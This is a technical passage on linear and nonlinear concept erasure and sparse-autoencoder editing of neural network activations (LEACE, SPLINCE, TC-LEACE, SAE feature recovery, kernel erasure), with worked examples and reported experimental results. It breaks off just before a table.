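However, the displacement isn't guaranteed to be short on every input, and the edit can lengthen an activation, as it does in the example when it moves $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a network, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with the matrix of an orthogonal projection, which only deletes a direction and so can't lengthen an activation. The guarantee still holds because both matrices send $\Sigma_{XZ}$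 to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

The size of the edit matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection with the same guarantee, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by their frequencies alone. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Both methods removed the same linear information about parts of speech, so someone who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on it.

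### INLP and R-LACE

Two earlier methods had the same goal but lacked the theorem. INLP (iterative nullspace projection, 2020) trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. INLP's weakness is that the classifier's direction usually differs from the direction between the class means. In the example, a least-squares classifier uses $2x_1 - x_2$, because subtracting part of $x_2$ cancels noise in $x_1$. Deleting that direction leaves $x_1 + 2x_2$, whose mean still differs between the classes, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only dimension left.

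The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to prevent this.

R-LACE (2022) uses gradient descent to train a linear classifier and an orthogonal projection against each other, the classifier to predict the property and the projection to prevent that prediction. The projection can be small, and Belrose and colleagues found that its results were close to LEACE's on BERT. But the guardedness depends on how well the training went, and LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

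### SPLINCE and the protection of a task label

LEACE keeps the activation close to the original on average, without regard to what anyone will use it for. If a property is correlated with a task, the edit may weaken exactly the signal that the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed SPLINCE, which erases a property while leaving the activation's covariance with a chosen task label $Y$ exactly as it was. The matrix now has two conditions to meet:

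$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

No matrix can meet both if the task and the property lie along the same direction.

Suppose both coordinates in the example have a covariance of 0.4 with the task label. LEACE reduces the first covariance to 0.2. SPLINCE has to send $(1, 0)$ to zero and leave $(1, 1)$ unchanged, and the only matrix that does this maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. Both covariances stay at 0.4, but the mean squared change rises from 1.5 under LEACE to 2.

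Whether this helps depends on whether the reader is retrained after the edit. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear reader retrained without regularisation will make the same predictions after any two erasures that send the same directions to zero. In the example, both edits leave only multiples of $x_2$, and retraining can correct for the difference in scale. A frozen reader keeps its old weights, so one that computes $x_1 + x_2$ returns $1.5x_2$ after LEACE and $2x_2$ after SPLINCE. The later layers of a language model are frozen when someone edits its activations during a run, so the choice between the two methods matters for activation editing. The covariance that SPLINCE preserves is still only a linear quantity, and preserving it doesn't guarantee anything about what nonlinear layers will do with the edited state.

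### Readers and losses outside the guarantee

The theorem concerns only the class means. In the example, let $x_2$ be Gaussian with mean zero in both classes, but with variance 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The total variance is still 2, so LEACE makes the same edit as before, and no affine reader can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But large values of $x_2$, positive or negative, now come mostly from the second class. A reader that picks the second class whenever $|x_2|$ exceeds 1.28 is right 80% of the time on the first class and 46% on the second, or about 63% overall.

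The guarantee is also limited to convex losses, which exclude the error rate. A probe that picks the second class only when $x_2$ exceeds 1.28 is an affine score with a threshold, and it is right about 56% of the time on activations that LEACE has perfectly guarded, where chance is 50%. A passed LEACE check rules out success for affine probes trained and scored with cross-entropy, but an auditor who reports accuracy may still see results slightly above chance.

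Belrose and colleagues doubt that any edit can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the erased concept while preserving the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Methods designed to block nonlinear predictors lack the closed-form solution and most of the proven guarantee.

### New data

LEACE estimates the class means from a sample, and the guarantee is exact only on that sample. On new activations, the true direction between the means differs slightly from the estimated one, so a small difference survives the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate its size. In whitened coordinates, with $d$ numbers per activation and $n$ examples of which a share $p$ have the property, the squared length of the surviving difference is about

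$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

This doesn't depend on how strongly the network encoded the property in the first place, as long as the signal was clear.

The formula converts to an AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gives 1. For activations of 2,304 numbers and 10,000 balanced examples, a linear reader given the surviving direction would reach about 0.75. With a million examples, it would reach 0.53. A real reader has to estimate the direction from its own data and will do worse, so He and colleagues treat these values as rough upper limits.

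They also measured the effect on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". They erased one attribute at a time from the activations of four image models. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. The formula guarantees this score, so this common check only confirms that the formula was applied correctly. On photographs of people not in that data, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, while small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

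### A classifier with more than two classes

The guarantee can fail even for a reader that looks linear. Researchers had argued that if no linear reader can recover a property, a language model's output layer can't either, since it is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this holds only for the raw scores the layer computes. The next two steps are nonlinear. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model or its user picks an output from them.

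Their counterexample uses four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with the property present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two. With the clusters at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, this is the earlier example in which a probe must detect whether two coordinates agree, and no affine reader can beat a constant guess. A softmax classifier trained on the same points, with one class per quadrant, can have the weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$. For large $\alpha$, it assigns nearly all the probability to the quadrant that contains the point. The predicted class alone then determines whether the property is present.

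A two-class classifier can't leak in this way. It decides by thresholding one affine score, so a reader that sees only the decision can do no more than a thresholded affine reader of the activation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for a simplified family of readers that output only two probability values. Their proof requires guardedness against that family, which LEACE doesn't always provide, as the 56% reader shows.

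They tested the argument on short biographies, using R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representation of each one. Softmax classifiers with only four to eight classes could recover almost all the gender information, but they had been trained to leak it, and their classes had no meaning of their own. In the two-class experiments, classifiers trained normally to distinguish two professions leaked little. The result therefore shows what an adversary could extract but is weaker evidence of what an ordinary model does. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, after many nonlinear steps in its later layers.

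### Conditional leakage

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of these biographies, which reduced the accuracy of predicting each person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions (root mean square across professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. This gap compares women and men within the same profession, whereas LEACE equalises the average activations of women and men across all professions.

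Call a state globally guarded if affine readers can't predict the attribute from it over the whole population, and guarded within the task if they can't predict the attribute among examples with the same task label. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that if the attribute and the task are associated, no state can be guarded in both ways and keep a linear signal for the task.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $s$ be any affine score, and suppose that it reveals nothing about the attribute within the task, so that its mean is $g_1$ for every group with a positive task label and $g_0$ for every group with a negative one. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of positive task labels among examples with the attribute, and $\pi_0$ the share among those without it. The mean score with the attribute is $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0)$, and similarly without it, so the two differ by

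$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0)$$

Global guardedness requires this to be zero. If the task and the attribute are associated, $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is not zero, so $g_1 = g_0$. The mean score is then the same for every task label.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. A score that averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others would therefore average 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. Global erasure requires these two averages to be equal, and a linear score can meet that requirement only by distorting the task, for instance by giving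 treated patients lower scores than untreated patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the difference between examples with and without the attribute separately for each task label, then removes those differences (at most two directions) with the usual whitening formula. Fitting it requires both task and attribute labels, but the result is a single affine map that needs no labels when applied. TC-LEACE deliberately gives up global guardedness, because the task itself still reveals something about the attribute.

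The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. Where no reader is named, the attack uses either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| What the reader predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
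| The same, with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the LEACE activations still separate those with a tube from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor could miss this leakage by comparing only the overall results, because the attack on the activations reaches 0.804, while the diagnosis alone predicts the tube at 0.886. TC-LEACE leaves about the same amount of leakage and recovers three quarters of what the linear probe had lost.

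Most of the 0.771 comes from the neural network, which neither edit was built to stop, and has little to do with the new theorem. The linear part is 0.606, and some of that is sampling error, since only 170 images in the collection show a tube without a pneumothorax. To separate the linear leak from sampling error, He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same activations they then attacked. After LEACE, logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak that the theorem predicts is therefore real but small here, and the damage to the linear probe is the larger effect.

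SPLINCE doesn't avoid the conflict, because it keeps the linear task signal by design. When the task and the attribute are associated, some linear information about the attribute must therefore survive within the task. Its results for retrained linear readers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. Subtracting the overall difference between images with and without a tube, which is in effect what Oracle LEACE does, was worse than no edit, raising the neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 among patients with the same diagnosis. Much of the overall difference comes from the pneumothorax, so subtracting it from the images with a tube overcorrects and marks them in a new way.

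On CelebA, He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of a task and an attribute before the main experiment, and 85 had enough images in every group. After LEACE, attackers given the task label averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the image model, and kept at least 91% of their original advantage over chance. Here too, neural networks account for most of the leakage. Logistic regression given the task label reached 0.579 on activations from CLIP, one of the four models, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

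The benefit of TC-LEACE also depended on the strength of the association. LEACE loses most of its task accuracy on comparisons between an example that has the attribute and one that doesn't. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of that loss for the most strongly associated pairs and made almost no difference for the middle third. It did slightly worse for the rest, where it removes up to two directions and LEACE removes only one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

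## Sparse autoencoder edits

The affine edits above take their directions from labelled examples of one property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations, and people name them afterwards. An edit to one feature is about as easy to write down as an affine edit, but it is much harder to establish what the feature's direction represents in the network and how later layers will respond when an activation moves along it.

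### How the edit works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$, a long list of feature strengths of which nearly all are zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compute it as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b))\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, and $b$ is a trained offset. (Other designs use a penalty on large codes, or a trained threshold for each feature.) The decoder multiplies each strength by its dictionary direction and adds up the results:

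$$\hat h = Wz + b$$

The columns $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of $W$ are the dictionary directions, which usually have length one. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$, but some error $e = h - \hat h$ remains.

An edit that passed on only the modified reconstruction would delete this error, and deleting even a small error can matter. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, with their SAE reconstructions and changed no features. At layer 16, the reconstructions accounted for 99.9% of the variance, so the error was only about 3% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. The success rate on simulated tasks still fell from 68% to zero. For another robot model, π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

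The usual edit therefore keeps the error. Writing the activation as $h = Wz + b + e$ and replacing only $z$ with a new code $z'$ gives

$$h' = Wz' + b + e = h + W(z' - z)$$

If the edit multiplies the strength $z_k$ of feature $k$ by $\gamma$, the displacement is $(\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 deletes the feature, and setting $\gamma$ to 2 doubles its strength. Deleting a feature with strength 4 adds $-4w_k$, while deleting an inactive feature adds nothing.

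An auditor can check which directions an edit used and how much of each, because the displacement always lies in the span of the feature directions whose strengths changed, and the differences $z'_k - z_k$ give the amounts. This holds even though the encoder is nonlinear. With TopK, for example, a tiny change in the activation can drop a feature from the code and turn a displacement of length 4 into zero. The edit is less restricted when it can change more features. If activations have 2,304 numbers, an edit that can freely change 2,304 linearly independent features can move the activation anywhere.

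### Overlap, error and labels

The list of changed feature strengths doesn't show everything an edit changes. When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.3, and an edit adds 10 to the strength of the first feature. The activation's dot product with the second direction rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3, although the edit didn't change the second feature's strength. If that dot product was zero before, and the encoder switches the feature on above 2, then encoding the edited activation would show the second feature as active. Later layers also take dot products with directions of their own, and the dictionary doesn't record how those directions overlap with the direction of the edit.

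The edit leaves the error $e$ unchanged, including any information it contains about the property the edit is meant to remove. Other features may also contain some of that information. Deleting a feature labelled "French" therefore gives no guarantee comparable to guardedness. An auditor has to compare class means or train probes to find out whether readers can still detect French. Behaviour that the deletion suppresses may also return later.

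A feature's label may be wrong, because researchers usually choose it by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most, and those inputs often share several properties. In a dictionary of 4,096 directions, Peng and colleagues found a feature that fired on mathematical transformations and also on a question about characters from the Transformers films. Deleting that feature to suppress mathematics would also interfere with text about the characters. The team's dictionary of 131,072 directions had separate features for the two topics.

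In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how well such labels work for image models. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a description written from a feature's strongest examples, followed by two similar photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. On photographs of birds and cars, the model was right 59–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 69–75% when they replaced the description with the strongest examples themselves, some inactive examples, and images reconstructed after raising and lowering the feature. The inactive examples contributed more of this gain than the reconstructed images did.

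### When a dictionary recovers the network's own features

More than one code can reconstruct the same activation perfectly. For example, a dictionary in the plane might have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ is then the sum of the first two, each with strength 1, but it is also the third with strength 1.41. Deleting the first feature moves the activation to $(0, 1)$ under the first code and does nothing under the second. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, there is a second encoder that obeys the same limit on active features but activates different ones on the same input.

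Theorems about recovery exclude such cases by assumption. The classical theory of sparse coding takes the dictionary as given and uses its coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If a code has fewer than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active features, no other code with as few active features produces the same activation. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.3 reduces this limit to two active features. Even the best possible dictionary of 16,384 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers has a coherence of at least 0.019, which gives a limit of 26. The SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on activations of this size had 80 to 320 active features and even larger dictionaries. The limit covers the worst case, and recovery can succeed well beyond it. But an SAE also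 has to learn the dictionary, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a lemma of this type only as intuition.

Peng and colleagues prove a result about the choice of dictionary, assuming that every activation is exactly $Az$, where $A$ is a fixed dictionary and $z$ has at most $K$ active features. For any $v$ with up to $2K$ active features, the length of $Av$ must be at least a fixed fraction of the length of $v$, which rules out the ambiguity in the plane. The data must also cover every combination of $K$ features thoroughly. Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same length condition can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. One with fewer directions would need at least twice as many active features.

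A real SAE is smaller than the true dictionary and only approximates the activations. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features less common than the $m$ most common ones. An SAE with $m$ directions and a nearly optimal loss recovers every feature for which

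$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem requires that exactly $K$ features are active on every input, that the SAE uses the same $K$, and that no feature always appears together with another. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, which is 128 for a dictionary of 16,384, times an unknown constant. In simulations, many more were recoverable.

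Real features often form hierarchies. For example, "dog" is never active without "animal". Peng and colleagues extend the principle to such features, but it then determines only when each feature is active, not a unique direction for it. An SAE can replace the dog direction $a_j$ with $a_j - 0.5\,a_i$, where $a_i$ is the animal direction, and make up the difference by increasing the strength of "animal" whenever "dog" is active. The reconstruction and the pattern of active features stay the same, but steering by adding 10 times the learned dog direction would also subtract 5 times the animal direction. Steering with a feature can therefore have side effects even when the feature detects its concept accurately.

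They tested the theory on two text-embedding models by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary products of dictionary size. However, a match required a cosine of only 0.7. At that threshold, a push along one direction moves the activation about as far perpendicular to the matching direction as along it, so two matching features could still make quite different edits.

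Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove uniqueness under different assumptions. They assume that each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, that a feature has substantial strength on average when present, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. They also limit how often features appear together. Among examples with a given feature, the share that also have any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.8%, and features for "dog" and "animal" would violate the condition. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached $1/\sqrt{n}$.

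Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training algorithm finds all the features if the features' directions are random Gaussian vectors. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under a still stronger assumption, that an activation almost never contains more than one feature.

The recovery theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Most people use an SAE to find out whether this is true. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly points out that earlier recovery proofs rest on specific assumptions about the dataset. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the assumptions fail, so a low reconstruction error does not confirm them. LEACE's proof, by contrast, needs only finite means and covariances, so it would hold even if the activations were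 Gaussian noise.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them in each activation, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK result shows that the features could be recovered from this data, so the failure came from the training method.

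When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The recovery principle predicts this bias toward common features. Because of the bias, a rare property may have no direction of its own to edit.

Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random control SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary SAEs. One control kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. Another kept the encoder weights random. A third let each dictionary direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

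The third control did nearly as well as a trained SAE. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. Automatically written descriptions of its features predicted when they would fire with 88% accuracy, compared with 90%. It also matched or beat the trained SAE on RAVEL, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language. The SAE with a fully random dictionary scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE.

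These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the dictionaries. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a learned component of 0.6, far more than the usual overlap between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The third control is therefore only partly random, and the fully random dictionary was clearly worse at editing. Still, a score around 0.6 is high for random directions. RAVEL trains a mask to select which of the 73,728 features to transfer. With so many directions available, this training can find a useful combination even if no single feature is meaningful, so a successful edit is partly due to the mask.

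A related control randomises the language model but not the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had similar scores for reconstruction and automatic descriptions to SAEs for trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can have an accurate description without being part of anything the network learned to compute.

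### Finding a feature and changing the output

People usually look for features whose strength correlates with some behaviour, then edit those features to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are equal on every natural input, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but adding to it alone doesn't change the output. More natural inputs wouldn't show which coordinate the output depends on, because the two differ only after an edit.

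Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which the data don't vary, then no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can determine the size or even the sign of its effect, unless one makes further assumptions about the network. The missing information is the gradient $\nabla F(h)$, which gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes as the activation moves. For small edits with displacement $\Delta(h)$, the average effect is approximately

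$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big]$$

and one backward pass through the network per input is enough to compute it.

They compared this quantity with linear probes on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or completing a simple sum. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. For features with the largest probe coefficients, the median effect of a small push was 0.25% to 0.76% of what the coefficient implied, depending on the model, while the gradient prediction was almost exactly right.

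The researchers also deleted features one at a time. Among deletions that had an effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token, and many features fire only on earlier tokens. For those features, it predicted no change, which counted as an error.

Guo and colleagues compared ways to find the candidate feature with the largest steering effect in each of 28 groups of prompts. Ranking candidates by gradient put that feature first in 16 groups, compared with 3 for a correlation-based importance score and 1 for the size of the probe coefficient. But the gradient is reliable only near the original activation. When they pushed features to five times their highest observed strength, most effects differed from the gradient-based prediction by more than half.

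### Recovered features that never fire

A dictionary direction can match a true feature almost perfectly even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. The good SAE recovered all 22, but for two of them the matching SAE feature never fired on 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so deleting it had no effect. The poor SAE recovered 18, and 3 of those matches were also inert.

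In an earlier run, Bal found that 17 of the poor SAE's 22 best matches were inert, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 77%. Only about a tenth of that SAE's matches had reached the 0.90 threshold, so the lower figures are a better guide to features that pass the usual test.

The inert matches in the later run arose because the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, with a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned one direction for features 1 and 8. Its encoder passes only positive values, so the direction fires for feature 1 and stays at zero for feature 8. The recovery score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts both as recovered. Checking the sign would have caught these cases before any edit.

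Steering can work where deletion fails. When Bal applied the shared direction at a negative strength, feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average. An auditor monitoring the code for feature 8 would never see it, even though editing along that direction controls it precisely, so detection and steering need separate tests.

The evidence from real models is much weaker. Bal checked a published SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, estimating each concept's direction from 16 prompts. Only 7 concepts passed a threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those was inert. The same dictionary direction was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This may be because the dictionary is poor or because the concept directions were poorly estimated.

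### Predicting side effects before steering

An edit that works may still disturb other things. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast this without running the edit. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in a later layer's SAE, then adding $\alpha w_f$ to the activation changes it by approximately

$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)^\top w_f$$

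A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later features. In place of the gradients, Duan used signs of overlap that take less compute, such as the average absolute cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, how often the feature fires together with others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output tokens.

For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the feature's dictionary direction at the last token and measured stability and side effects. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the change in output scores on one text and the mean change over all texts. Side effects are the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in output scores. A linear model trained on the measurements that take little compute predicted the number of moved features,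 before that division, with rank correlations of 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.61 for Pythia-70M, 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. Crowding among dictionary directions was the best single predictor of this number for GPT-2, at 0.47, but the direct effect on output tokens predicted it better for Pythia and Llama.

Duan then used such predictions to choose features and steered them on new texts, with 25 to 32 features in each group:

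| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Side effects, predicted clean | Side effects, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The gains in stability were statistically significant for GPT-2 and Pythia, and the reductions in side effects were significant for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. The reduction for GPT-2 was no longer significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The largest practical benefit was in Llama, where the chosen features had about a quarter fewer side effects for the same change in output. But their stability was only 0.22, so even features the method rated as clean changed the output very differently from one text to the next.

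The method is useful for ranking candidates, but it can't certify an edit. It has to be trained on measured edits in each model, because the best predictors differ between models. With a Llama dictionary four times as wide, the predictions still beat the baselines, but the benefit of choosing features this way was less stable. The count of side effects also depends on a second SAE, so it misses any changes that SAE's encoder can't detect.

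## Kernel and neural-network erasure

LEACE provably prevents affine probes from recovering the erased property, but small neural networks can often still recover it. Preventing this without destroying the rest of the activation usually takes a nonlinear edit. Researchers have built such edits from kernels and trained networks, and have repeatedly found that a property that looked erased was only hard for one kind of probe to recover.

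### Adversarial removal

An early approach, which Elazar and Goldberg (2018) applied to tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trains networks against each other. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, a classifier predicted the tweet's sentiment from that vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicted the writer's race (a label inferred from location and wording). Each training step updated the adversary to predict race better and the encoder to make that prediction harder. This method trains the encoder instead of editing its activations, but both approaches require checking the result.

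The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance on this balanced data, and stayed there, with 49.0% after 50 training passes. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same vectors. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a classifier had reached 64.5%, so the method removed some but not all of the information about race. New classifiers also outperformed the adversary at predicting gender and age. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once all reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

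During training, the encoder keeps changing in response to the adversary, so the adversary's failure shows only that one set of weights fails against the current encoder. The new classifier was trained against an encoder that no longer changed, which is why an auditor has to train new classifiers after the erasure has finished.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A kernel's similarity score for two activations equals an ordinary dot product after a fixed function $\Phi$, the feature map, has turned each activation into a different and usually longer list of numbers. For activations with two coordinates, take the kernel $k(x,y) = (x^\top y)^2$. Multiplying it out gives

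$$x_1^2y_1^2 + x_2^2y_2^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2$$

which is the dot product of $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(y)$ for $\Phi(x) = (x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt2\,x_1x_2)$.

In the earlier example, both coordinates are +1 or −1 and the concept is whether they agree. No affine reader of the activation can beat a constant guess, but the third feature gives the answer, so a linear reader of the features is always right. If a method needs only dot products, replacing each one with the kernel lets it use these features without computing them. For activations of 2,304 numbers, a squared kernel with a constant added has about 2.7 million features, but evaluating it takes one dot product, one addition and one multiplication. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features.

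Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) moved linear erasure into such a feature space in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. As in R-LACE, they trained a linear classifier against a projection that deletes a direction, but on features instead of activations. The classifier's weights and the deleted direction are both weighted sums of the training examples' features, so the calculation needs only kernel values. Doing it exactly would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the team approximated each feature vector with 1,024 numbers.

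They tested the method on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, using 15,000 words with a male or female bias. The erasure worked inside the feature space, where a linear classifier trained on the projected features predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common label.

### The pre-image problem

A component that takes activations as input can't use a projected feature vector. Finding an activation with matching features is called the pre-image problem, and often no such activation exists. In the two-coordinate example, every activation has the features $(1, 1, \pm\sqrt2)$, and setting the third feature to zero gives $(1, 1, 0)$. No activation has these features, because both coordinates would have to be $1$ or $-1$ and their product would have to be zero.

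Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a network $f$ to find an approximate match. If $P$ is the projection, the network minimises

$$\lVert P\Phi(x) - \Phi(f(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)\Phi(f(x))\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the distance between the new activation's features and the projected ones, and the second penalises anything left along the deleted direction. In the example, the loss is lowest at the four points $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$. A network could reach this minimum by sending every state whose coordinates agree to $(1, 0)$ and every other state to $(0, 1)$, but its output would reveal the concept completely, even to a reader with the same kernel.

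The finished edit is therefore not a projection. For GloVe, it is a residual network with two hidden layers and about 400,000 weights. A property that holds in the feature space is not guaranteed to hold for the edit's output.

### Protection against one kernel and against others

Before erasure, every kernel predicted gender from the word vectors with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy after erasure and the return to activation space, averaged over several settings of the erasing kernel. The readers in the last three columns have their own settings.

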